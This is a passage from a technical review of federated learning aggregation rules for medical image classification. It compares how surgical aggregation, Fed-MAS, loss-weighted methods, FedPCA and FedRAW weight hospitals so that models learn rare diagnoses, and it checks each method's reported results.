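| 80% to D | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| All to D | +4 | −2 |
| D's output for cardiomegaly, E's for effusion | +4 | +4 |

With a single weight, the two changes always add up to 2, so increasing one disease's change reduces the other's by the same amount. A separate weight for each disease avoids this tradeoff.

Results on heart traces (ECGs) from three real sources give an idea of the size of this trade-off. Dege and Hoog Antink, in *Label-Aware Federated Learning Improves ECG Classification in Heterogeneous Hospital Settings*, gave each source one weight, based on its share of the cases of each diagnosis. Combined with a penalty that keeps local models close to the shared one, this raised AUROC on the smallest source from 0.913 under FedAvg to 0.942. On the largest source, AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.957 for FedAvg and 0.951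 for training on that source alone. The penalty accounts for some of the gain on the smallest source, since it also beat FedAvg there when combined with weights by size. On the pooled test data, all the methods were within 0.008 of each other, so the trade-off was not visible in the overall score.

Surgical aggregation would reach the last row of the table only if each hospital annotated nothing outside its own speciality. When two hospitals annotate the same finding, the method averages their last-layer weights for it equally, so a hospital with three cases counts as much as one with 3,000. If all the hospitals annotate the same findings, the method is FedAvg with each hospital weighted equally in the last layer. It would therefore not help with the rare diagnoses in Fed-ISIC2019 unless the server treated a centre with no images of a diagnosis as not annotating that diagnosis.

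The feature layers are still subject to the old limits. Each hospital's loss is an average over the findings it annotates, so finding $c$ makes up a share

$$\sum_{k \in S_c} \frac{a_k}{|C_k|}$$

of the objective that trains the features, where $|C_k|$ is the number of findings hospital $k$ annotates. With equal weights for NIH and CheXpert, each of the seven common findings gets 7.4%, and each finding that only one of them covers gets 3.6% or 3.8%. For a rare finding, nearly all of the images behind that share are negatives. Copying an output doesn't create any new positive images, and the copied output has to work on averaged features that differ from the ones it was trained on.

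Copying can also give the shared model a wrong estimate of how common a disease is. In the earlier example, hospital C's model might have learned that 20% of images show the rare disease. If the server copied C's output for that disease, the shared model would overestimate the odds about 50-fold at hospital A, compared with 15-fold under equal weights. A separate decision threshold for each hospital could correct this, but someone would have to set each threshold.

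### Results on NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC

Kulkarni and colleagues first divided the NIH images among simulated clients and removed labels to control how much the label sets overlapped. With four clients and identical label sets, surgical aggregation and averaging with a partial loss both had a mean AUROC of 0.82 over the 14 findings. With no overlap, surgical aggregation scored 0.78 and the partial loss 0.66. The two methods differ only in how they merge the last layer, so the comparison isolates the effect of class-by-class averaging fairly well. Part of the drop from 0.82 to 0.78 is unavoidable, because without overlap only one of the four clients has labels for each finding.

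The group also offers a proof that training converges however much the label sets differ. The proof assumes that ordinary averaging converges, and it does not guarantee how well the final model recognises any particular disease.

The more realistic test had two clients, one with the NIH images and the other with CheXpert, and a model with 20 outputs. The external test set was MIMIC-CXR, which neither client trained on and which has the same 13 findings as CheXpert. The table gives mean AUROCs. The published tables report results for the seven shared findings and for all findings, so the columns for findings in only one collection are calculated by subtraction and could be off by 0.02.

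| | NIH, shared | NIH only | CheXpert, shared | CheXpert only | MIMIC, shared | MIMIC, CheXpert only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH alone | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 | | 0.74 | |
| Trained on CheXpert alone | 0.82 | | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Pooled images | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Averaging, partial loss | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Surgical aggregation | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

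On images from the two training collections, surgical aggregation does about as well as separate models trained on each, and its single model covers all 20 findings. On MIMIC it does better than either separate model, including on findings labeled only in CheXpert. The NIH images presumably helped with those findings by improving the model's features.

The comparison with the partial loss may overstate the advantage of surgical aggregation. The partial-loss method does well on the seven shared findings at NIH but is close to guessing on the other seven. Halving each round's progress should only slow learning, not prevent it. The NIH client used a step size one fifth of CheXpert's, and training ended after 25 rounds without improvement, so the baseline may have stopped before it had learned these findings. The pooled model is also a weak baseline because its training counted missing labels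 as negatives, according to a later version of the paper. A pooled model with a partial loss would have been a fairer upper limit.

There is little evidence on rare findings. The tables average over findings, and the controlled experiments vary the number of clients, the label overlap and the amount of data, but not how rare a finding is. The closest test varied dataset size, using two clients with overlapping label sets. As each client's share of the NIH data fell from a half to a tenth, the AUROC of surgical aggregation fell from 0.82 to 0.76, so averaging class by class did not make up for a shortage of images. AUROC also would not reveal a copied output that overestimates a disease 50-fold, because it depends only on how a model ranks images.

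### Class-by-class averaging since 2025

The group published a revised version as *From Isolation to Collaboration* (2025). In *Federated Class-Heterogeneous Report Labeling with Surgical Aggregation* (2026), Shah, Kulkarni and colleagues applied the method to radiology reports, from which a classifier extracts the labels that image collections depend on.

Other researchers have replaced the plain mean with a weighted mean that has a weight $a_{k,c}$ for each client and class. *Choice Outweighs Effort* (2025) sets this weight to the client's share of the images of that class. For the rare disease at hospitals A, B and C, the weights would be 26%, 10% and 65%, so C would mostly determine the output despite having only 5% of all the images. Two systems for satellite networks, *MLFCIL* (2026) and *FedOrbit* (2026), also weight by class counts. Unlike surgical aggregation, these rules handle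 the case in which a hospital annotates a disease but has no examples of it.

Image counts don't reflect how varied the images are. *Intrinsic Training Signals for Federated Learning Aggregation* (2025) weights each client's output for a class by how much the features vary across the images of that class that its model classifies correctly. This could favour a hospital with a wide range of cases, but a hospital whose model classifies only one image of the class correctly would get no weight, because one image has no variance. *Class-Competence Aggregation* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on computer networks, uses each client's own F1 score for the class. It averages the hidden layers in the ordinary way, because a client weak on one class may still have useful features. For a rare disease, an F1 score from a handful of cases would be very noisy, even though the method smooths scores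 over rounds.

In *One Round Is All You Need*, Mahanipour and Khamfroush (2026) avoid the problem of shared feature layers by not training them. Every hospital runs its X-rays once through the same frozen network, pretrained on MIMIC-CXR. For each finding it annotates, the hospital sends the difference between the average features of its positive and negative images, along with a matrix describing how its features vary together. The server adds these up over the annotating hospitals only and solves one linear regression per finding. The result is identical to a regression on the pooled features with the same label scaling, so local training causes no drift. Rare positives also get the same total weight as common negatives. But because each hospital sends an average, three cases at one hospital again count as much as 300 at another.

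With eight NIH findings and eight clients, surgical aggregation's balanced accuracy was 69.7% when each client left out one finding and 68.5% when each labelled only one. FedAvg on the same frozen features fell from 64.3% to 50.0%. The paper also reports an 18-point lead over FedMLP, which guesses missing labels by comparing an image's features with the averages for images that do and don't show the finding. That lead is hard to trust because FedMLP scored 50.1% here after 50 rounds, while Sun and colleagues had reported 70.1% after 500 rounds with a different network. Their warm-up takes 50 rounds, so with their settings FedMLP would not yet have started guessing labels.

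Because the features are frozen, the results depend on the earlier training. When Mahanipour and Khamfroush switched to a network trained on everyday photographs, the best balanced accuracy with one finding per client was 59.7%. Even a balanced accuracy of 68.5% would mean many false alarms for a rare disease. If a finding were present in 0.9% of images, the prevalence the paper gives for pneumonia, and recall were 68.5% on both positive and negative images, only about one in 50 positive calls would be right. Both this study and FedMLP kept only the eight NIH findings with the most positive cases, so neither tested the six rarest.

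Another approach is to use a model that compares an image with a written description, such as a chest radiograph showing effusion, so that it needs no separate output for each finding. Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026) adapted such a model in *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*. Hospitals with different label sets can then share one model without matching up their outputs. The server again uses one weight per hospital, and the choice of weights still affects performance. When the server merged the four hospitals' separately trained models once, mean AUROC was 0.781 with equal weights and 0.743 with weights by size, which let the largest collection dominate. After five rounds with equal weights, the mean was 0.802 on five findings common to all four collections and 0.734 on their full label sets, which include rarer and harder findings.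 Missing labels are still a problem during training, because an image whose only abnormality is one the hospital doesn't annotate gets the description "no findings".

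## Fed-MAS and other rules that weight hospitals by the shared model's errors

A server that gives each hospital's whole model a single weight can still favour a rare disease if it bases the weights on where the current shared model performs badly. Fed-MAS, which Elbatel and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives more weight to hospitals whose images the shared model represents poorly. Other rules use a hospital's average error, or how far its model departs from the average model. These rules do the opposite of ShapFed, which favours hospitals whose models agree with the average. They suit a hospital with a disease of its own, but they can also favour a hospital with blurred images or wrong labels, because bad data also produces large errors and an unusual model.

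### A fixed reference for every hospital

In Fed-MAS, every hospital downloads the same public network, MoCo-V2, which its developers trained on everyday photographs without labels. Nobody trains it further, so it gives all the hospitals the same reference. For each image $x$, the hospital computes the features $y'$ from the frozen network and the features $y$ from the shared model, using a small extra network called a projector to put the shared model's features into the same format. After scaling both to length 1, it computes their distance:

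$$d(x) = 2 - 2\, y \cdot y'.$$

The distance is 0 if the features point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles.

At the start of a round, hospital $k$ averages this distance over its images of each disease $c$, giving $D_{k,c}$. It measures the distance again during local training, giving $\hat D_{k,c}$. It then combines them into one number, the rescue factor, which the server turns into an aggregation weight:

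$$R_k = \sum_c D_{k,c}\, \hat D_{k,c}, \qquad a_k = \frac{R_k}{\sum_j R_j}.$$

Each hospital also changes its local training by using a balanced loss, which corrects for class imbalance in its own data, and adding a term that pulls the shared model's features towards those of the frozen network. This term is a form of distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another.

On gastrointestinal images, Elbatel and colleagues found that the distance was larger for classes with fewer images in the whole federation, even at clients with a different class mix. A likely reason is that images from rare classes have had little influence on the projector. The distance seems to track which classes the model has learned least about, but it is not an error rate, because it doesn't depend on whether the model's diagnosis is correct.

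Suppose the distance is 0.2 for each of seven common diseases and 0.6 for a rare one, both before and during training. Each common disease then adds 0.04 to a hospital's rescue factor and the rare one adds 0.36. A hospital with only the common diseases scores 0.28, a clinic with only the rare disease scores 0.36, and a hospital with all eight scores 0.64. Their weights are 22%, 28% and 50%.

This favors the clinic, but the number of cases doesn't affect the score, because each hospital averages over its images of each disease before adding the averages together. One case of the rare disease raises a hospital's score as much as a hundred would. Hospitals A, B and C from the earlier example all have both diseases, so Fed-MAS would weight them equally if the distances were the same at each.

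### Results on gastrointestinal images

HyperKvasir contains 10,662 images of the digestive tract in 23 classes. Elbatel and colleagues count a class as common if it has more than 700 images and as rare if it has fewer than 70. They divided the images among eight clients, first so that each client had a similar mix of classes and then with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.5$. The table gives the shared model's accuracy in percent, averaged over the classes in each group.

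| | Common | Medium | Rare | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar class mixes** | | | | |
| FedAvg | 94.1 | 72.9 | 3.1 | 58.1 |
| FedAvg, balanced local loss | 93.2 | 74.6 | 9.1 | 60.3 |
| Fed-MAS | 94.3 | 72.9 | 15.9 | 62.1 |
| **Unequal class mixes** | | | | |
| FedAvg | 86.2 | 70.3 | 8.0 | 56.2 |
| FedAvg, balanced local loss | 89.6 | 68.7 | 16.4 | 59.2 |
| Fed-MAS | 93.0 | 72.5 | 16.2 | 61.6 |

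Fed-MAS recognizes rare classes much better than plain FedAvg in both divisions. The comparison with the balanced local loss is more informative, because Fed-MAS uses the same loss and adds only the distillation term and the new weights. With unequal class mixes, these two additions do not improve recognition of the rare classes, although the result varies less between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points instead of 5.4.

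Judging from the balanced accuracies, seven classes are common, nine medium and seven rare. With unequal mixes, Fed-MAS gains 2.5 points of balanced accuracy over the balanced loss, about 1.5 from the medium classes and 1.0 from the common ones. With similar mixes, it gains 1.8 points, all from the rare classes, even though its weights should have the least effect when the mixes are similar.

In that division the weights can hardly change the class shares, and the weights should be nearly equal because the clients would have similar rescue factors. The gain more likely came from the distillation term. A network trained on a very large set of photographs may supply useful features for a disease with too few images to learn them from, and this would help no matter which clients hold those images. The weights might also have had a small effect, because a class with a few dozen images cannot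 be spread perfectly evenly over eight clients.

The experiments cannot settle this, because Elbatel and colleagues tested distillation without the new weights only with unequal mixes. Distillation alone raised balanced accuracy from 59.2% to 60.2%, and adding the weights raised it another 1.4 points, to 61.6%. In an appendix, they also varied the strength of the distillation term in both divisions, but the scores at zero strength are identical to those of the balanced loss alone, so that test does not separate the effects of distillation and the weights either.

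Retraining the last layer separately had a larger effect than the hospital weights. With unequal mixes, it raised balanced accuracy from 59.2% to 63.1% for the balanced loss and from 61.6% to 65.1% for Fed-MAS. The choice of frozen network made little difference. Replacing MoCo-V2 with CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, gave 61.4%.

The rare-class figures also rest on very few images. In five-fold cross-validation, each test set contains a fifth of the data, so it has fewer than 14 images of each rare class. The rise in average recall from 9.1% to 15.9% is a total of 48 points across the seven classes, so recognising half the cases of one class could account for all of it.

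### Fed-ISIC2019 and skin tone

Elbatel and colleagues also tested Fed-MAS on the six centres of Fed-ISIC2019. They describe FedAvg as weighting by number of images, so this test appears to include the comparison with size-based weights that the ShapFed and CELM papers leave out. Balanced accuracy was 78.2% with the balanced loss, 79.2% with distillation added and 80.9% with Fed-MAS. The standard deviations over the five folds were about two points.

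The paper says it evaluates the shared model, but these scores look more like those of the locally trained models. An appendix reports scores for both kinds of model on the first fold. The shared model scored 72.8% with the balanced loss, 72.9% with distillation and 74.1% with Fed-MAS, while the local models scored 79.8%, 80.1% and 83.3%. On that fold, the weights raised the shared model's score by 1.3 points over the balanced loss. The paper gives no results for individual diagnoses, so it is unclear whether squamous cell carcinoma or dermatofibroma benefited.

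A third test concerned differences within a diagnosis. Elbatel and colleagues divided skin-lesion images among four clients by whether the skin was light or dark, and one client had mostly images of dark skin. Fed-MAS gave that client the most weight. Balanced accuracy on dark skin rose from 74.8% with the balanced loss to 77.0% with Fed-MAS, while on light skin it fell from 73.9% to 73.4%.

The standard deviations for dark skin were 5.4 and 6.6 points, so a rise of 2.2 points is weak evidence of improvement. Accuracy was already higher on dark skin, so if fairness means similar performance in both groups, Fed-MAS made fairness slightly worse by widening the gap from 0.9 to 3.6 points. Overall balanced accuracy hardly changed, at 74.6% compared with 74.5%.

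### What is known about demographic groups

Larger tests of demographic fairness concern common diseases. In *FairFedMed*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) compiled eye images from 16,681 patients of a Boston hospital, 49% of whom had glaucoma, and divided them among three artificial sites with different demographic mixes. They also treated CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as separate hospitals, sampling 10,000 chest X-rays from each so that disease prevalence was 40.5% in both.

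The main measure divides the overall AUROC by one plus the sum of the gaps between each group's AUROC and the overall figure. An overall AUROC of 80% with two groups at 85% and 75% becomes 72.7%. On two-dimensional eye images, ordinary averaging (FedAvg) and a fairness method called FedHEAL had overall AUROCs of 73% to 78%, but only 65% to 69% after this adjustment. Ordinary averaging therefore left sizeable gaps between groups even though the disease was common.

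Li and colleagues reduced some of these gaps by changing the model rather than the aggregation weights. Their method, FairLoRA, adds a small trainable component to a frozen network and gives each demographic group its own scaling factors within that component. On the MIMIC-CXR images, FairLoRA's AUROC was 85.6% for White patients and 82.3% for Black patients, compared with 81.7% and 70.9% for a method that trains only text prompts. On the eye images, however, some differences between groups in error rates and positive prediction rates were slightly larger with FairLoRA than with prompt-based methods.

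Because Li and colleagues kept disease prevalence equal, their chest benchmark isolates demographic differences but cannot show how weighting affects rare diseases. Some groups are also tiny, such as Spanish speakers, who make up 1.6% of the eye patients, or about 18 people in each site's test set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of the patients come from an affluent urban area.

### Weights that follow the loss

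The simplest way to find where a model is failing is to ask each hospital for its average loss. The best-known method of this kind, q-FedAvg, raises each hospital's loss to a power before averaging:

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{q+1}.$$

Here $F_k$ is hospital $k$'s average loss and $p_k$ is its ordinary weight, usually its share of the images. Each hospital's weight in the gradient of this objective is proportional to $p_k F_k^q$. With $q = 0$ this is the ordinary weighted objective, and as $q$ grows, the hospitals with the largest losses dominate. The original algorithm also adjusts the length of each update, but many later comparisons use only normalised weights based on the losses.

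Suppose the shared model has a loss of 0.05 on images of the common disease and 3 on images of the rare one. Hospital A's average loss is then 0.065, B's is 0.080 and C's is 0.64.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Share of the rare disease | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q = 0$ | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.55% | 10,000 |
| $q = 1$ | 54% | 12% | 33% | 7.1% | about 3,700 |
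| $q = 2$ | 14% | 4% | 83% | 16.6% | about 730 |

These weights adapt during training, unlike CELM's, which stay fixed after the first rounds. Once the shared model recognises the rare disease, C's loss falls and so does its weight. But A's 40 cases hardly raise A's average loss, because it also includes 7,960 easy images. A rule based on the average loss can therefore give more weight to a hospital where the rare disease is common, but not to a large hospital with a few scattered cases.

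Xu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Fairness in Dermatological Disease Diagnosis through Automatic Weight Adjusting Federated Learning*, use an exponential instead of a power:

$$a_k = \frac{e^{m F_k}}{\sum_j e^{m F_j}}.$$

The setting $m$ starts at 1 and can rise to 3 if the largest loss stays more than 1.5 times the smallest. If two hospitals have losses of 1.0 and 1.5, the second has 1.6 times the weight of the first at $m = 1$ and 4.5 times at $m = 3$. The number of images at each hospital doesn't affect the weights.

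They tested this method, FedAuto, on 16,003 photographs of nine skin conditions. Each of the six clients held photographs of one skin type, from type 1 (the lightest) to type 6 (the darkest, with only 634 images). The accuracies are in percent.

| | All images | Skin type 5 | Skin type 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, weights by size | 61.5 | 53.5 | 46.7 |
| Equal weights | 61.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| q-FedAvg | 62.5 | 57.6 | 48.3 |
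| Exponential of the loss, $m = 1$ | 63.2 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| FedAuto | 64.3 | 63.1 | 57.5 |

FedAuto has the highest overall accuracy and does much better than FedAvg on the darkest skin (type 6). The test set has only about 127 images of type 6, so the gain of 10.8 points is about 14 images. Xu and colleagues do not report the variation between runs. Oddly, equal weights do not help type 6, even though they raise its weight from 4% to 17%, so FedAuto's gain is hard to attribute to extra weight alone. Raising the limit on $m$ from 3 to 4 lowered overall accuracy to 63.0% and widened the differences between skin types, so the method needs careful tuning.

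In this experiment, each client's data cover one skin type, so client fairness and demographic fairness are the same. They would differ at hospitals that treat patients of every skin type. A hospital's average loss could be low even if the model did badly on its few patients with dark skin, just as A's loss barely reflects its 40 cases.

After federated training, Xu and colleagues let each client adapt the model to its own skin type, then chose versions whose accuracies were within five points of one another. For type 5, they chose a version with 73.8% accuracy although a later one reached 80.9%. This makes the results more equal by giving some patients a less accurate model, without improving the model for any other group.

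### Weights that follow differences between models

FedCE combines a hospital's errors with the direction of its update. Jiang, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*, designed it for segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or other structure instead of naming a disease. For each hospital, FedCE considers what the others would produce without it. The first score is

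$$1 - \cos(u_k, u_{-k}),$$

where $u_k$ is the hospital's update and $u_{-k}$ is the combined update of the others. The second is the error that a model averaged from the other hospitals makes on hospital $k$'s validation images. After scaling each score to sum to one over the hospitals, FedCE multiplies or adds the two and accumulates the results over rounds to set the weights.

FedCE's direction score gives a Maverick more weight when the shared model is failing to learn its disease, whereas ShapFed's score for it falls. In the earlier example of six hospitals, one has a disease that the other five push the model away from. Applying FedCE's score to that disease's vector alone gives the Maverick 21% of the weight if the other five together push half as hard as it does, and 58% if they push twice as hard. In practice FedCE compares whole updates, so one disease would have a smaller effect.

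The largest gains in the experiments were for a hospital with unusual images. On retinal photographs from six sources, the fifth source's Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, was 40.8% under FedAvg, 44.7% under q-FedAvg and 33.8% under CGSV, which rewards agreement with the average. The multiplying version of FedCE raised it to 57.3% and raised the mean over all six sources from 78.3% to 83.1%, but a model trained only on the fifth source's data did far better on that source, at 79.8%. On prostate scans, where the hospitals' images were more alike, the mean rose only from 87.8% to 88.3%.

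Jiang and colleagues also removed each hospital in turn to measure how much performance fell without it. On the retinal images, these losses correlated at 0.95 with FedCE's weights and at −0.40 with weights based on size. The results are good evidence that FedCE finds hospitals with distinctive data, but they concern fairness between hospitals, and neither task involves a choice between common and rare diagnoses.

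A hospital's model may also be more unusual in some layers than in others. Fed-LWR, which Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Perspective to Boost Performance Fairness For Medical Federated Learning*, introduced, therefore gives each hospital a separate weight for each layer $m$:

$$a_k^m = \frac{1-\delta_k^m}{\sum_j (1-\delta_j^m)}.$$

The similarity $\delta_k^m$, which lies between 0 and 1, compares the features that the hospital's model computes for the hospital's images with those that a plain average of all the models computes for the same images. Small differences in similarity can produce large differences in weight. For example, a hospital with a similarity of 0.90 gets twice the weight of one with 0.95. Each round also requires an extra exchange, because the hospitals need the plain average before they can measure their similarity to it.

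On prostate scans from six sources, Fed-LWR raised the mean Dice score from 88.8% under equal weights to 93.3%, compared with 91.6% for FedCE and 88.9% for q-FedAvg. The standard deviation across hospitals fell from 4.5 to 1.0 points. When Yan and colleagues used the similarity in a single layer to weight the whole model, the mean was 91.7%, so weighting each layer separately helped. But this does not give each disease its own weight, because all the outputs in the last layer still share one weight per hospital.

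### What a high loss can mean

In the example with hospitals A, B and C, the server receives only C's loss, 0.64. The loss would be the same if C had no rare cases but a fifth of its labels were wrong and the model had a loss of 3 on each of those. Blurred images could also produce it. A hospital with a rare disease needs more weight, at least until the model has learned the disease, but one with wrong labels should have less. Giving more weight to a hospital with poor images may help its patients, but it makes the model worse for the other hospitals.

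Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Federated Medical Image Classification Against Quality Shift via Inter-Client Progressive State Matching*, measured this last case. They divided the ISIC 2019 skin images among 20 clients and added visual noise to the images of four. They then tested the shared models on clean and noisy images, with these accuracies in percent:

| | Clean images | Noisy images |
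|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, weights by size | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 39.7 | 33.6 |
| q-FedAvg | 65.2 | 44.5 |
| FedCE | 62.2 | 45.3 |
| FedISM+ | 67.2 | 52.1 |

Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri and colleagues proposed, concentrates on the client with the highest loss. Here it performed worse than FedAvg on both kinds of image. q-FedAvg, which favors high-loss clients less strongly, did better on both.

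FedISM+, Wu and colleagues' own method, looks for the highest loss that a small change in the model's parameters can produce and weights hospitals by a power of that loss. Local training also aims to keep this loss low, which tends to produce models that do better on new images. On brain scans, the weights alone raised accuracy over FedAvg by 7.7 points on noisy images but lowered it by 3.3 on clean ones. Adding the change to local training brought the gain over FedAvg to 10.2 points on noisy images and 1.3 on clean ones.

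Wrong labels are harder to handle because giving them more weight helps nobody. They are a realistic concern in archives such as MoleMax, where pathologists had confirmed few of the diagnoses. Methods that guard against bad data often reduce the weight of clients with high losses, so combining one with a rule that gives those clients more weight can cancel the benefit to unusual hospitals. In *FedPCA*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by checking whether the loss is high on images that the model seems able to tell apart.

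### Separating unusual images from wrong labels

FedPCA adds a second measurement, the dispersion score, which does not use the hospital's labels. The hospital groups its images into clusters and calculates how far apart the clusters' average features are:

$$S_k = \log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} n_{k,j}\, \lVert \bar\mu_k - \mu_{k,j} \rVert^2}{M-1}.$$

Here $n_{k,j}$ is the number of images in cluster $j$, $\mu_{k,j}$ is their average feature vector, $\bar\mu_k$ is the average over all the hospital's images, and $M$ is the number of classes. A high score means the model separates the images clearly.

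Ordinary images with correct labels produce a low loss and high dispersion, while unfamiliar images produce the reverse. If the loss is high even though the model separates the images well, the labels may be wrong. Each round, the server fits a mixture of three bell-shaped distributions to the hospitals' pairs of scores and treats images from the group of hospitals with unexpectedly high losses as mislabelled.

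In one version of FedPCA, the server excludes those hospitals' data from training. In the other, they keep only images for which the model is very confident and replace the original label with the model's prediction. The aggregation weights are then proportional to

$$\hat n_k\, r_k\, e^{-q S_k},$$

where $\hat n_k$ is the number of images kept and $r_k$ is the reliability of their labels. Unlike in q-FedAvg, $q$ here sets how much extra weight goes to hospitals with low dispersion.

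Wu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, and on brain scans and ISIC 2019 with 20 clients each. They added noise to the images of 10% of clients on CIFAR-10 and 20% on the medical datasets. In the tests below, they also gave random wrong labels to all the images of another 20% of clients on CIFAR-10 and another 10% on the medical datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean or noisy test images, whichever is lower.

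| | CIFAR-10 | Brain scans | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, weights by size | 64.0 | 74.4 | 37.8 |
| q-FedAvg | 65.7 | 75.4 | 43.4 |
| FedCE | 59.8 | 75.9 | 42.0 |
| FedGA with FedCorr | 45.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 |
| FedPCA, data excluded | 79.8 | 80.2 | 54.4 |

FedGA is another fairness method, and FedCorr is a defence against wrong labels. On skin lesions, FedGA scored 48.0% alone and 22.7% when combined with FedCorr. FedPCA gave the four clients with noisy skin images about 37% of the total weight, compared with 20% under FedAvg.

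Much of FedPCA's success comes from detecting wrong labels. On brain scans, it scored 79.0% without the extra weight for low dispersion and 72.8% without the protection against wrong labels. With that protection added, FedISM, the predecessor of FedISM+, scored about the same as FedPCA on brain scans (80.1%) and slightly higher on CIFAR-10 (81.7%), so the detection step could also be useful with other weighting rules.

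In this study, however, "rare" means images with added noise, not rare diagnoses. Wu and colleagues also gave wrong labels only to clients with clean images, so no client had both problems. It is uncertain whether FedPCA would recognise a hospital with a rare disease. If the shared model cannot distinguish the disease from common ones, dispersion should be low and FedPCA should give the hospital more weight. But the model's features may separate the disease well while its last layer misclassifies it, as tends to happen when a model is trained without the disease. The hospital would then have high loss and high dispersion, like one with wrong labels.

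In a small federation, the server could also easily assign a hospital to the wrong group, because a mixture of three two-dimensional distributions has 17 adjustable numbers and six hospitals supply only 12 measurements per round. In the version that excludes data, the federation would then lose the hospital's rare cases. In the other version, if the shared model were confident that those cases were moles, the hospital would train the shared model to call them moles.

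## FedRAW: weighting hospitals by how few others hold their diagnoses

FedRAW gives more weight to hospitals with diagnoses that few other hospitals have. Before training starts, each hospital reports what share of its images shows each diagnosis. The server therefore does not have to work out whether a high loss comes from an unfamiliar disease or from wrong labels, as it would if it weighted hospitals by their losses. Bajpai and colleagues designed the method for asynchronous training, in which the server updates the shared model without waiting for all the hospitals. This kind of training can leave the model unable to recognize a disease even when the hospitals that treat it have plenty of images.

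### Averaging updates as they arrive

An ordinary round lasts as long as the slowest hospital takes. If five hospitals train for one hour and a sixth for five hours, the first five spend four hours out of every five waiting. In asynchronous training, each hospital sends in its model when it is ready, picks up the latest shared model and starts again. The simplest scheme, FedAsync, mixes each arriving model $w^k$ into the shared model $w$:

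$$w \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,w + \beta\, w^k,$$

where $\beta$ is smaller if the hospital started from an older version of the shared model.

Under this scheme, a single hospital's images can pull the model a long way, so later methods average several models at a time. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) introduced FedBuff, which collects $K$ updates in a buffer and then applies their average. *FedFa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the last $K$ models. Each time a new model arrives, it replaces the oldest, and the method takes a new equal average. In one of the paper's comparisons, the same amount of training took 4,630 seconds with FedAvg, 1,482 with a buffer and 959 with an update at every arrival.

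Saving time this way reduces slow hospitals' influence on the shared model. In the example above, each fast hospital sends five models for every one from the slow hospital, whose long-run weight falls from 16.7% to 3.8%. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, call this "heterogeneity amplification", since the shared model drifts towards fast clients' data.

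The slow hospital's model is also out of date by the time it arrives. *Tackling the Data Heterogeneity in Asynchronous Federated Learning with Cached Update Calibration* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) bounds how slowly FedBuff converges. One term in the bound multiplies the delays by the differences between the clients' data, so delays should do most harm where label skew is strong.

*Asynchronous Federated Learning for Web-Based OCT Image Analysis* (Alam, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) compared FedAvg with FedBuff on 2,064 retinal scans divided among 20 simulated clients. The most common of the seven labels was age-related macular degeneration, with 1,231 scans, and the rarest was retinal artery occlusion, with 22. The best macro-F1 was 67.8% with FedAvg and 29.5% with FedBuff, which often labelled other diseases as macular degeneration. When the only task was to tell macular degeneration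 from healthy eyes, FedAvg scored 95.8% and FedBuff scored 79.2%.

This comparison may exaggerate the harm. Alam and colleagues limited FedBuff's server step size to 0.1, so the server applied at most a tenth of each average update to the shared model, whereas FedAvg applies all of it. The FedBuff model may not have finished training. The delays were also random, so no disease depended on clients that were always slow.

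### Losing a class without losing accuracy

Bajpai and colleagues tested that situation with handwritten characters. They divided a dataset with 47 classes among 30 clients and trained a small network with FedFa. In a control experiment, no characters were concentrated at a few clients, and all clients were equally fast. In a second experiment, three characters each appeared at only two clients, while the others each appeared at 20. Accuracy on the three rare characters was 16.9%. When the clients with the rare characters were also slower than the rest, accuracy on those characters fell to 2.3%, and the model misclassified every test image of one of them. Overall accuracy was between 75% and 77% in all three experiments.

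Balanced accuracy would not have shown this loss either. The test set has 400 images of every character, so balanced accuracy equals overall accuracy, and three of the 47 classes make up only 6.4% of it. Losing three of eight diagnoses would be much more visible. In a task with dozens of diagnoses, only separate results for the rare ones would reveal the loss.

The dataset is balanced, so these characters were rare only in that few clients had them. A buffer of ten models often contained none from those clients. If all 30 clients were equally fast and their models arrived in random order, about half of the averages would include no client with a given rare character. In the main experiments, the six clients with rare characters took a little over twice as long as the others, so they supplied about 10% of the models instead of 20%. About 71% of averages would then include no client with a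 given rare character. Every model in such an average comes from a client whose training lowers that character's score.

### One slot and one score for each client

FedRAW changes FedFa's buffer in two ways. If a client already has a model in the buffer, its new model replaces the old one, so a fast client cannot fill several slots. The server also replaces the equal average with a weighted one. Let $m_c$ be the label coverage of class $c$, the number of clients with at least one image of it. Client $k$'s score and its weight in buffer $B$ are

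$$S_k = \sum_c \frac{\pi_k(c)}{m_c}, \qquad a_k = \frac{S_k}{\sum_{j \in B} S_j},$$

where $\pi_k(c)$ is again the share of the client's images that belong to class $c$.

Suppose 30% of a client's images belong to a class that two clients have, and the rest belong to classes that 20 clients have. The client's score is 0.3/2 + 0.7/20 = 0.185. A client with only the common classes scores 1/20 = 0.05. If the buffer holds one client of the first kind and nine of the second, the rare-class client gets 29% of the weight instead of 10%.

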